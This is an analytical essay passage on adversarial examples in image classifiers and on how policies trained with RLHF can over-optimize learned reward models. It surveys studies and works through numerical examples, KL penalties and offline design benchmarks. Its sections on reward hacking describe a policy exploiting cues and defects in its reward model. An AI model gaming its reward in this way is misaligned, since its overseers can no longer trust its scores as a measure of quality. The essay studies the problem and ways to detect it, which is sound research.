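The fixed-shift set is a good test of the bolder claim. Suppose attacks towards "cat" work only through overlap, by faintly activating the ear feature and a hundred unrelated ones. In the fixed-shift set, real ears appear in images labelled "deer", so a new network would learn to associate ears with deer. It could use the hundred faint traces to recognize images attacked towards "cat", but ordinary photographs of cats don't contain those traces, so it would mislabel ordinary cats. But networks trained on this set classified many ordinary images correctly,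 so some of what the attacks add must also occur in ordinary images of the target class.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* suggests that training on attacked images works because the attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This could explain the fixed-shift result only if those combinations also help identify ordinary images of the target class. They would then be much like the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

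Superposition is therefore a poor replacement for the 2019 hypothesis, but it adds to that hypothesis by explaining how a network might hold very many weak cues in a limited number of units. It also gives a reason why separately trained networks could share a defect, since similar data can lead them to store features in similar arrangements. An attack on such a defect would transfer, and would look like a shared feature in the reaction score that Crawford and colleagues used. The ring-shaped data don't prove that this happens, because evidence for a neighbouring class was itself a weak clue to the label. But they make transfer weaker evidence that an attack has changed an informative pattern.

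### Fragile details of visible patterns

If some of these fragile patterns do occur in ordinary photographs, they could be small details of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, or artefacts of the data set that have no connection with anything visible. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) makes this distinction and describes the details as entangled with robust features.

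To test for entanglement, the researchers trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, which teach mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks. If the non-robust features were unrelated to the visible ones, rebuilding a dog's visible features wouldn't restore its non-robust features, and the networks' accuracy would be no better than chance.

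Networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels classified 21% to 23% of the rebuilt images correctly. Faint traces of visible features could explain that result, so the researchers repeated the test with fixed wrong labels, as in the fixed-shift set. These networks still scored 11% to 14%, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. On larger photographs in nine classes, networks scored 22% to 24% in the same test, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

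The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the result for larger photographs is more convincing. At least some non-robust features seem to be fine details of things that people can see.

The researchers also found that attacks aimed at a specific wrong label transferred much better if they came from a slightly robust network. They suggest this is because robust features are more universal, so an attack that changes them affects more networks. Light adversarial training might also help by removing defects peculiar to the attacked network, which would otherwise be easier to exploit.

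### Whether people respond to the same changes

If adversarial changes alter details of visible patterns, people might be slightly sensitive to them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built attacks against ten networks at once. They first added a layer to each network that blurred images roughly as the eye does. The attacks could change pixel values by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, which was enough for people to notice but too little to change what the picture showed. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

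Participants made more mistakes on attacked images than on unaltered ones. To check whether the attack was only degrading the images, Elsayed and colleagues also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Of the 35 participants who judged cats and dogs, 29 did worse on attacked images than on unaltered ones, and 22 did worse on attacked images than on those with the flipped perturbation.

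In another condition, neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. In all three pairs of classes tested, people chose the class the image had been altered towards more often than chance, so the changes influenced which class they chose. With unlimited time, however, people generally still recognized the original object.

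Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In an experiment with the same design and number of participants, the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with flipped perturbations. When other participants judged cats and dogs without a time limit, they were wrong on 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. Such large changes might have caused this difference by hiding useful parts of the picture.

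They therefore ran further experiments with smaller changes, of 2 to 16 on the same scale. Participants looked at two altered copies of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Across three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people chose the picture the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

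In one of these experiments, with changes of only 2, participants made the choice the attack favoured on 52% of trials. A network that played no part in building the attack did so on 85.3%. If both had followed the attack on some trials and guessed on the rest, people would have followed it on only 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

The bias was too small to make participants mistake an omelette for a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues report that people made few errors when they only had to name the object in an altered image, even with changes of 16. But the effect is reliable, and the images that most affected a separate network also affected people slightly more on average, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

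The results show that some adversarial changes contain information about the target class that people can detect. They don't show that people rely on non-robust features, because the changes might contain faint traces of robust ones. The random-label set has the same problem. Consistent with this, participants preferred attacks built against self-attention networks, whose perturbations contained more visible edges. Both studies also built attacks against several networks at once, which favours patterns that those networks share, so an attack on a single network might affect people less.

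Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, instead tested whether people can guess the label a machine will give an image. They used many kinds of images, including collages of features, patterns like television static, handwritten digits, natural photographs and 3D objects. People could often guess the label. This is some evidence of overlap between human and machine vision, but people can guess that a machine will label a pattern a "baseball" without seeing a baseball themselves. Many of the images were also far from subtle.

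In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Participants seemed to guess from superficial features, such as colour, and from the limited choice of answers. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. The 2023 paired comparisons are better evidence of shared sensitivity because both pictures showed the same object and the alterations were much smaller.

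### Knowledge or artefact

People barely respond to patterns that are very informative to networks, which raises the question of whether the networks have detected something about the world. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this question with a puzzle from Nelson Goodman. Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald seen before that time is both green and grue, yet we expect later emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of similarity to track properties that helped our ancestors survive.

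Buckner points out that this doesn't make our sense of similarity the best one for science. Some birds see colours that most humans can't, and plumage that looks dull to us may be striking to them. Networks might likewise detect real properties that people miss. He speculates that such complex patterns could help networks predict how proteins fold.

But a pattern can be predictive without being a property of the thing we want to study. Buckner's example is lens flare, which reveals where the light in a scene comes from but is partly a product of the lens. He calls such patterns artefacts, and argues that researchers have been too quick to divide everything into signal and noise.

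The distinction exposes a gap in the relabelling experiments. Suppose people mostly photograph cats indoors in poor light, and cameras add a faint grain to the images. The grain would predict "cat" in new photographs taken under similar conditions, so a network that had learned only the grain would do well on an ordinary test set. The pattern would be real, but it would come from the lighting and cameras, and a network that relied on it would fail on cats photographed in sunlight.

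Buckner uses "non-robust" less carefully, to mean that humans can't understand the feature, whereas the 2019 definition concerns what an attacker can reverse within a stated limit. These properties are separate, since a slightly bluer sky is visible but easy to change, and the entanglement results suggest that other fragile features are parts of familiar objects.

One of Buckner's proposed tests is triangulation, or checking whether the same feature appears under many different methods. The evidence so far is mixed. Non-robust features from supervised networks carry over well between network designs, poorly to other training methods, and at most slightly to people. But a method can miss a real pattern because it isn't sensitive enough, as human eyes miss some colours in a bird's plumage. Agreement between very different methods is therefore good evidence that a pattern is real, while disagreement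 is much weaker evidence that it is an artefact. Buckner warns that triangulation works only if researchers know which differences between methods matter.

He also suggests judging whether a feature is an artefact by asking whether changing it changes anything else. On one cycling route, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a disturbance of vision. The aura predicted that he was in that forest, but medicine that removed it would not have changed the forest. By this test, the faint texture in a cat photograph is an artefact, because altering it leaves the cat unchanged. The test would also count the cat's ears in the photograph as an artefact, which few people would accept, because painting over them leaves the cat unchanged too.

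The intervention test therefore doesn't separate patterns that only networks use from those that people use, and Buckner accepts that it may be too strict as a general requirement. It is better at separating patterns that are useful for prediction from those that are useful for intervention, since a pattern that is good enough for sorting photographs may be no help to someone who wants to change what it predicts.

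## The argument from classifiers to learned objectives

Developers use a reward model to change the responses it scores, not just to sort them. The research on adversarial examples suggests an argument for why this could go wrong even with a very accurate reward model:

1. Training fits a learned score to people's judgments of a sample of items.
2. Some cues predict those judgments without being part of what makes an item good.
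3. Training gives weight to such cues.
4. An optimizer can change some of them more cheaply than it can raise quality.
5. Accuracy on the sample therefore puts no limit on the score's error for the items an optimizer ends up with.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes a version of this argument. It describes the reward model as a helper for training a main system, and predicts that the main system will exploit the helper's weaknesses because it is trained to get a high score.

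### What training rewards

Training fits the score only to sampled judgments, because the Bradley-Terry loss covers only the pairs that people compared. The loss therefore does not penalize a wrong score on a response that nobody sampled.

Cues that predict judgments without being part of quality are also easy to find. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. An apology doesn't make an answer more accurate, but in some comparisons the more careful answer might also be the more apologetic one.

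It is less certain which of these cues models learn to use in training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* found that networks trained by different methods rely on different fragile patterns. Reward models usually start out as language models and take text as input, so we can't learn from experiments on photographs which cues they use.

The argument holds as long as the learned objective gives weight to some non-robust cue, whether or not that cue is predictive. Engstrom and colleagues point to proofs that overfitting and high-dimensional inputs can also make a model vulnerable, and an optimizer would exploit an accidental weight just as readily. Whether the cue is predictive matters more for the repair, because removing a predictive cue usually reduces accuracy.

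### The price of a higher score

Suppose a policy can add 0.2 to its score by getting its facts right, which takes ten units of training effort, or 0.1 by sounding more confident, which takes one unit. Ten units spent on tone add 1.0, five times as much as ten units spent on facts. But if the reward model stops giving extra credit for tone after 0.3, tone stops helping after three units, and further gains have to come from getting facts right. The damage therefore depends on how far the optimizer can push a cue as well as on how little training effort the cue takes.

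Easily produced cues explain why quality might stop rising, but it would fall only if strengthening a cue also made the response worse. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) includes an extreme example, where the prompt was a request for an example of a company that gives back to its community. The over-optimized response names no company and fills the page with repeated phrases about ensuring transparency and integrity, leaving no room for an answer. It scored 7.1 under the reward model but −0.9 under the "gold" reward, which stands in for true quality.

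According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing a fixed reward model typically improves true quality at first, but quality often declines later. We would expect this if a policy first made the easy improvements that raised true quality and then ran out of them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimizer that extracts every increase in reward it can.

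The FAR.AI essay subjectively rates several uses of a helper model by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive is to do so. Training against a learned reward rates medium for ability and high for incentive. Training a model to imitate examples rates low for incentive, because the model gains nothing by fooling anyone. A tool used only to audit a finished model rates medium, partly because developers may use its results to decide which training runs to stop, which puts some optimization pressure on the tool even though nobody trains against it directly.

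### Selecting and editing

The example of the 900 weak cues shows how much depends on what the optimizer can do. Suppose the label is +1 for a good item and −1 for a bad one, the score is the average of the cues, and none of the cues is part of what makes an item good. Good items score 0.1 on average and bad ones −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.033 in each group.

An optimizer that can only choose among existing items might take the highest score out of 1,000, half of them good. The best good item will score about 0.20. A bad item would have to be nine standard deviations above the bad average to match it, and the chance that a bad item wins is less than one in a trillion. Selection works here because nobody has touched the cues, so they still follow quality. For a natural item with a score of $x$, the odds that it is good are

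$$\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = e^{180x}$$

A score of 0.1 gives odds of about 66 million to one, and 0.3 gives about $10^{23}$ to one. We can trust higher scores more.

Now suppose the optimizer can edit items. It takes a typical bad item and raises every cue by 0.4, which is less than half the ordinary noise in a single cue. The item's score rises from −0.1 to 0.3, which is six standard deviations above the average good item and higher than the best of the 1,000 natural items. The item is still bad, but the formula would give odds of $10^{23}$ to one that it is good, because the formula only holds for items whose cues nobody has changed.

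Keeping the best of several responses is pure selection. Reinforcement learning also starts as selection, because it reinforces responses that the policy already produces. After many rounds, however, the policy may produce responses that it would almost never have produced at the start, which is closer to editing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that overoptimization can occur with both methods, so selection is not always safe.

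### When selection fails as well

Selection can fail when part of the score varies independently of quality. Suppose one item in 100 contains an odd string of characters that adds between 1 and 100 points, and good and bad items are equally likely to contain it. If we compare a random good item with a random bad one, the bad one scores higher only about 1% of the time, so the test accuracy is about 99%. But about ten of any 1,000 items contain the string, and one of those will almost certainly score highest. That item is good about half the time, no better than a random pick.

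Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is quality and $X$ is an error independent of quality, and work out how the average quality of items scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose an item scores 11, and qualities of 0 and 1 are both common. Either the quality is 1 and the error is about 10, or the quality is 0 and the error is about 11. If the error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error above 10 is about 40,000 times as likely as one above 11, so the quality is almost certainly 1. But if the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, an error above 10 is only 1.21 times as likely as one above 11, and the high score is almost no evidence of high quality.

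Errors that thin out this slowly are called heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed enough and quality is not, the average quality of the selected items falls back to the average of all items as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed, like the normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected items rises without limit.

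They also examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most tests suggested light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they accept that real errors are probably not independent of quality. One of the tests also used only 16,000 sampled responses, which would usually miss a flaw that affects one response in a million.

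*solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, an essay that compares image attacks with the wider problem of AI alignment, similarly argues that failures on high-dimensional inputs can be almost impossible to find by chance and still be very numerous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. If the reward model badly overrated one in a trillion of them, there would be about $10^{458}$ overrated responses, but a test on 10,000 random responses would almost certainly include none. An optimizer could still find them by following the score upwards.

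In this sense, test accuracy puts no limit on the error at the optimum. The error could still be small, since a reward model might happen to be right about the responses that a particular policy reaches. For images, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the set of inputs a network classifies as "cat" fills so much of image space that any other image lies extremely close to it. The same would have to be shown separately for highly scored text. If it held, almost any response would be close to one that the reward model overrates.

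### Staying near the starting policy

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy is a multiple of the KL divergence, which compares how likely each response $y$ is under the new policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if the two policies are identical. A policy that wrote only the top 1 in 1,000 of its original responses would have a divergence of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. If the penalty has a weight of $\beta$, the policy with the best balance of score and penalty is

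$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, if one response scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^4$, or about 55. The ideal policy only reweights responses the starting policy could have written, so it is a softer form of selection rather than free editing.

In the 900-cue example, suppose the starting policy writes good and bad items equally often. A weight of $\beta = 1/360$ is weak enough for every cue to rise by 0.4, as in the edited item. But good items already score 0.2 more than bad ones, so the same reweighting multiplies the odds of a good item by $e^{0.2 \times 360} = e^{72}$. The resulting policy inflates its cues, but nearly all the items it writes are good.

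We can't always count on this. If the starting policy never writes a correct proof, the reweighting has no correct proofs to make more likely, so only the cues become more common. Reinforcement learning may also fail to reach the ideal policy, and Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

The penalty fails completely when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain worthless response one time in a million, and the reward model gives it 1,000 points. If the new policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10 points. Its divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.08, compared with 0.69 for a policy that writes only the better half of the original responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an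 arbitrarily small divergence.

They searched for text that the 7-billion-parameter reward model scores highly, and found no response that would raise the average score much with little divergence from the starting policy. The best response was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search might do better, but on this evidence the penalty seems to give real protection against bizarre text. It gives less protection against a confident tone, because the starting policy already uses one often.

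### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Researchers limit attacks on images to tiny changes, which can't turn a dog into a cat, so they know the right label for the altered image without asking anyone. Text has no such natural limit. Deleting the word "not" can turn good advice into bad advice, and a complete rewrite can leave the quality unchanged.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried two existing attacks that change a response only slightly, one by swapping in synonyms and the other by altering the style. Under their strict test, an attack succeeded only if the attacked reward model scored the changed response above average and a gold model scored it near the bottom. Neither attack succeeded on any of the 128 prompts. They point out that such attacks were designed for weaker models and for single inputs, whereas reward models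 compare pairs.

An optimized policy doesn't have to keep its changes small. Justin Gilmer, George Dahl and colleagues note in a position paper, summarized in *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018), that even real attackers can often input whatever they want. Without a limit on the size of changes, the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature no longer applies directly, because an optimizer that can rewrite the whole response could reverse almost any cue. The relevant comparison is then between how hard it is to produce the cue and how hard it is to produce quality.

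Researchers who study changes in data offer a better way to connect classifiers to reward models. They see small perturbations as one case of a wider weakness, in which models rely on superficial correlations and fail when those correlations change. Attackers, fog and new cameras can all change them. Protection against one kind of change needn't carry over to another, and adversarial training can make an image network worse at recognizing things in fog. On this view, optimizing a policy against a reward model is another way of changing the data, and an unusually harmful one because optimization pushes the data in the direction that raises the score. The argument about reward models then doesn't depend on imperceptible changes.

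Many of the cues in text are also easy to notice. People can't see the texture that tips a classifier from "cat" to "dog", but they will notice if a hundred responses all begin with an apology. Developers can then penalize the apology or collect new comparisons. This weakens the analogy considerably for single, obvious cues, but less for hundreds of faint ones, such as slight preferences for certain words, because each would look harmless on its own.

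The labels differ too, since a reward model learns from people's opinions, and a cue can influence those opinions. This also makes adversarial training harder to apply to reward models, because researchers can assume that an altered photograph keeps its original label but have to ask someone to judge a strange new response.

Alignment researchers disagree about how much these answers would be worth. Some suspect that people's values only make sense for fairly familiar situations, and that judgments far outside them are close to random, so a powerful search could find arguments or outcomes that people wrongly approve of. Others reply that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly, notice that something is odd and take more time over it. It is also unclear what "wrong" means here, because we can check an image classifier against a person's judgment but have no further authority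 to check a person's values against. The usual suggestion is to compare a quick judgment with what the same person would conclude after more thought and discussion, which is sensible but makes labels much more expensive.

Finally, developers can retrain a reward model on what the policy has started to write, whereas an image classifier stays fixed while it is under attack. A defender of current practice can say that the reward model only has to be right about the current policy's responses for long enough to allow a small improvement, after which people label some new ones. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers have to pay for more labels.

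The number of corrections needed could vary enormously, depending on what the reward model learns from each one. Suppose 20 stock phrases each raise the score without improving the answer. If each correction teaches the reward model to ignore one phrase wherever it occurs, 20 corrections are enough. If each teaches it only that one exact combination of phrases is bad, there are 1,048,575 combinations to correct. According to the FAR.AI essay, fresh human feedback helps, but the policy may find new weaknesses faster than people can correct them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes keeping the reward model up to date by feeding it information from the policy's internal states, so that the policy no longer optimizes against a fixed target.

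I expect retraining to work well for readable cues that people dislike once they see them, but it can't correct a cue that people like.

### Three failures and how to tell them apart

A response can get an undeserved high score because the policy has exaggerated a predictive cue, because one reward model has a defect, or because the raters themselves reward a cue. Three tests help to distinguish these causes.

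| Source of the high score | Does the cue predict choices in held-out pairs? | Do separately trained reward models also score it highly? | Do fresh raters prefer a response with the cue added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive cue that can be pushed | Yes | Usually | No |
| Defect of one reward model | No | No | No |
| Cue that raters reward | Yes | Usually | Yes |

For the first test, pairs in which only one response has the cue are more informative than overall accuracy on held-out preferences. Overall accuracy isn't enough because a reward model can be accurate with or without the cue. If people preferred the response with an apology in 60% of such pairs, apologies were predictive. If they preferred it in 50%, the reward model's higher scores for apologies are more likely to be an accident.

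The transfer test is the one that Nakkiran used on images, where attacks on the defects of one network hardly affected others. The method of Bukharin and colleagues is surprisingly similar. They train a policy to write responses that maximize

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

where $R_1$ is the score from the attacked reward model, $R_2$ is the score from a second one, and $\lambda$ is typically above 1. A cue that raises both scores equally doesn't help, so the search favours weaknesses that the two models don't share. It will tend to miss predictive cues that both have learned.

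They also trained two reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. On ordinary responses, the size of the models' disagreement was almost unrelated to the gold score (a correlation of −0.05), but on responses from the attack the correlation was −0.70. Part of that stronger correlation comes from the attack's design, since it looks for responses that the second model scores badly, and the second model learned from the gold model's labels. A large disagreement is still a useful warning, although we can't conclude much from a small one.

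Agreement between models is harder to interpret. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to raise the scores from one language-model judge, and the scores from other judges rose too. The judges might share a predictive cue, a taste that people also have, or a defect inherited from similar training, and we can't tell which from transfer alone.

Transfer is also easy to confuse with a test of quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a review, interprets the gap between the optimized reward model's score and a held-out reference model's score as a measure of how much the policy exploits quirks of the reward model. But in the experiments it refers to, the reference is the gold model that supplied the training labels, so it stands in for the human raters. A gap could come from a quirk of one reward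 model or from a predictive cue that every reward model trained on those labels would learn.

Researchers can separate these cues from the ones that raters reward by collecting new human judgments. The reward model that adds 1.5 points for a confident tone, for example, gives the confident version of an answer an 82% chance of winning. Researchers could write both versions of many answers and ask new raters to choose between them. If the raters chose the confident version 82% of the time, the reward model would have matched their preference exactly. If they chose it half the time, all 1.5 points would come from a correlation in the training data. If they chose it 60% of the time, their preference would be worth $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, and the correlation would account for the other 1.09.

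In the 82% case, the reward model would score perfectly on every test based on preferences, even if the policy's confident tone hid mistakes. More comparisons from the same kind of rater would only confirm that score. To find the mistakes, someone would have to check the answers another way, such as by running the code or looking up the tax law.

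## Optimizing against learned scores in images, design problems and games

Outside language, researchers can often check an optimized item without relying on human judgment. A simulator can show whether a robot walks, and a game of Go has a winner. When no raters are involved, an undeserved high score usually arises because the optimizer exaggerated a predictive feature, exploited a flaw specific to one model, or reached a region where the model had no data.

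These causes can overlap. Suppose that among past robots, with legs between 10 and 50 centimetres long, longer legs went with faster walking. A model that extends the trend might give its highest score to a robot with three-metre legs, even though that robot would fall over. Leg length is a predictive cue, and three metres is also far outside the range of the data. Training several models can help, because their predictions tend to agree on a real trend and differ where the data don't constrain them.

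### Raising a class score by changing pixels

A classifier's score for "cat" can serve as a target for optimization. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used PGD to maximize such scores for adversarially trained networks. To make a picture of class $y$, they drew a blurry starting image $x_0$ from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class, and then looked for

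$$x = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\ L(x', y)$$

The results contain recognizable animals and objects. With small variations, the same method turned horses into zebras and rough sketches into realistic animals.

Santurkar and colleagues didn't try this with ordinary networks. They rely instead on an earlier finding by Tsipras and colleagues that attacks on robust networks, unlike those on ordinary ones, make an image look like another class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) directly compared the two. It used a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards a class, and a robust classifier gave better pictures than an ordinary one from the same random start. The diffusion model supplies much of the realism in both cases, so the gap would probably be larger without it.

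The cat-and-dog score $s + 50t$ shows why the two kinds of network differ. A typical dog, with a shape of −1 and a texture of −0.05, scores −3.5. If a unit of shape and a unit of texture take the same amount of pixel change, the smallest change that reaches a typical cat's score of 3.5 raises texture by 0.14 and shape by only 0.003, so the picture still shows a dog. If adversarial training has removed the weight on texture, the score is just $s$, and the optimizer has to move the shape from −1 to 1 to reach a typical cat's score.

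*MAGIC* (2022) mentions two explanations from other researchers for why adversarial training would lead to recognizable pictures. One is that the network learns more high-level features, and the other is that its gradients stay closer to the directions in which natural images vary.

The protection extended to changes much larger than those used in training. The ImageNet network had trained against changes of length 3, but the optimizer could make changes of length 40, which is about 26 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly. This matters for policies, which have no such limit. The network's scores were a good target even though it was only 45% accurate on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

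Even so, the optimized pictures were less realistic than their Inception Score suggested. This score uses a separate classifier, and is high when that classifier labels each picture confidently and the pictures cover many classes. The ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. But they did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to other classifiers and make them confident. A defect of one network wouldn't transfer like this, but a predictive cue or a defect shared by both classifiers could, and the two measures can't show which it is.

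Santurkar and colleagues adversarially trained a network to tell horses from zebras, limiting how much each pixel could change. The network seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and optimizing a zebra picture for "horse" failed to produce a convincing horse. Blue sky presumably predicted the label in the training data, even though it isn't part of the horse. Small pixel changes can't create or remove blue sky, so adversarial training didn't discourage the network from relying on it. Santurkar and colleagues recommend richer training data, on which a network can't do well by looking at the background.

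### Style transfer and robust layers

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by optimizing its pixels against a network's internal layers. A content loss keeps the result close to the photograph, and a style loss moves it towards the painting. The method works with VGG, an older image classifier, but fails with ordinary ResNets. In a comment on the 2019 paper, Reiichiro Nakano showed that adversarial training made a network better at style transfer, even though it wasn't trained for that task.

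Robustness didn't seem to explain VGG's success, because its predictions are not much more robust than those of a ResNet. In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues found that the choice of network mattered far more for the style loss than for the content loss, where an ordinary ResNet worked fine. The style loss uses only a network's first few layers, so they measured the robustness of each layer $f$ separately:

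$$R(f) = \frac{\text{average over } x \text{ of } \max_{\delta} \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert}{\text{average over } x, z \text{ of } \lVert f(x) - f(z) \rVert}$$

The numerator is the furthest, on average, that a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ can move the layer's output. The denominator is the typical distance between the outputs for two different images, $x$ and $z$. If an attack can move the output by 2 and two images typically differ by 10, $R$ is 0.2. At $R = 1$, a small change can move the output as far as replacing the image with another would, so low values mean a robust layer.

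The first few layers of VGG and of AlexNet, another old network that works for style transfer, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet. Engstrom and colleagues then computed the style loss from one layer at a time. Style transfer worked with the robust early layers of VGG and AlexNet but failed with their later ones. With the robust ResNet, even the last layer gave some style transfer, which helps rule out the explanation that early layers work simply because they are early.

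The evidence is a correlation across a few networks, with success judged by eye. It also doesn't show the type of failure, because $R$ measures only how far an optimizer can push a layer. A layer could be easy to push because it detects faint, informative patterns or because it has defects.

### Designing from past data

In offline design optimization, engineers have a fixed collection of past designs, such as proteins or robots, with a measured quality for each. They train a model $\hat{f}$, called a surrogate, to predict quality, then search for a design that maximizes the prediction. The simplest search is gradient ascent, which changes the design in small steps that raise the prediction, much as PGD changes an image. Nobody measures a new design until the search is over, so the surrogate's errors can't be corrected along the way. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field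 by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), uses the term "objective hacking" for a search that exploits the surrogate's errors on designs unlike those in the collection.

Such errors can mislead a search even if they are pure noise. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for designing aircraft wings, writes the predicted score of design $i$ as $s_i = y_i + \epsilon_i$, where $y_i$ is its true quality and the error $\epsilon_i$ averages zero over randomly chosen designs. Suppose 2,000 designs all have a true quality of 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the half that resemble the past data and 1 for the unfamiliar half. The highest score will be about 0.3 in the familiar half and 3.2 in the unfamiliar half, so the search will pick an unfamiliar design whose score is far above its true quality. In *WingBench*, the errors also vary most for designs far from the data, and optimization moves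 toward those designs.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, tried to make the surrogate more cautious. During training, their method takes past designs and improves them with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. It then lowers the surrogate's scores for these optimized designs and raises its scores for the past designs, while still fitting the measured qualities. The loss is

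$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\left[\hat{f}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{f}(x)\right]\right) + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\left(\hat{f}(x) - y\right)^2\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of past designs, $\mu$ is the distribution of optimized ones, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. In practice, the method adjusts $\alpha$ so that optimized designs score, on average, at most a fixed margin above past ones. The margin is half a standard deviation of the measured qualities for continuous designs and two for discrete ones such as DNA sequences. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it roughly within the region where the surrogate has learned to be cautious.

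They compared this with gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate and on the lowest prediction from an ensemble of surrogates. Each method proposed 128 designs, which the researchers scored with the benchmark's true objective. The table shows six of the seven tasks. Each task has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Best past design | Plain ascent, best of 128 | Plain ascent, median | Ensemble, median | Conservative, median |
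|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| DNA that attracts ribosomes | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.608 |

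On the three robot tasks, a typical design from plain gradient ascent was far worse than the best design already in the data. For the ant-like robot, even the best of 128 designs was worse. The conservative surrogate did much better on all three tasks. Over all seven tasks, the normalized score for the best of 128 designs averaged 0.985 with the conservative surrogate and 0.750 with plain ascent. For the median design, the averages were 0.590 with the surrogate, 0.464 with plain ascent, and 0.574 with another method, which learns to generate designs for a requested score.

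Plain ascent worked well on superconductors and protein-binding DNA, where its median design beat both the best past design and the conservative method's median. The DNA sequences have only eight letters, so just 65,536 are possible, and a search can't go very far from the data. In the hopping robot task, by contrast, the controller has 5,126 adjustable numbers and there are only 3,200 past examples. The superconductor result is less certain, because the names of the benchmark tasks indicate that the "true" score there, as in the ribosome task, comes from another learned model. If both models make the same mistake, the benchmark score won't reveal it.

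The number of steps also matters. Trabucco and colleagues tracked true quality during the search and found that plain ascent could do well if stopped at the right step, but quality soon fell if it continued. This is overoptimization without human raters. Quality stayed high for longer with the conservative surrogate. Oddly, within the range they tested, a larger margin made the search more stable, even though it makes the surrogate less cautious.

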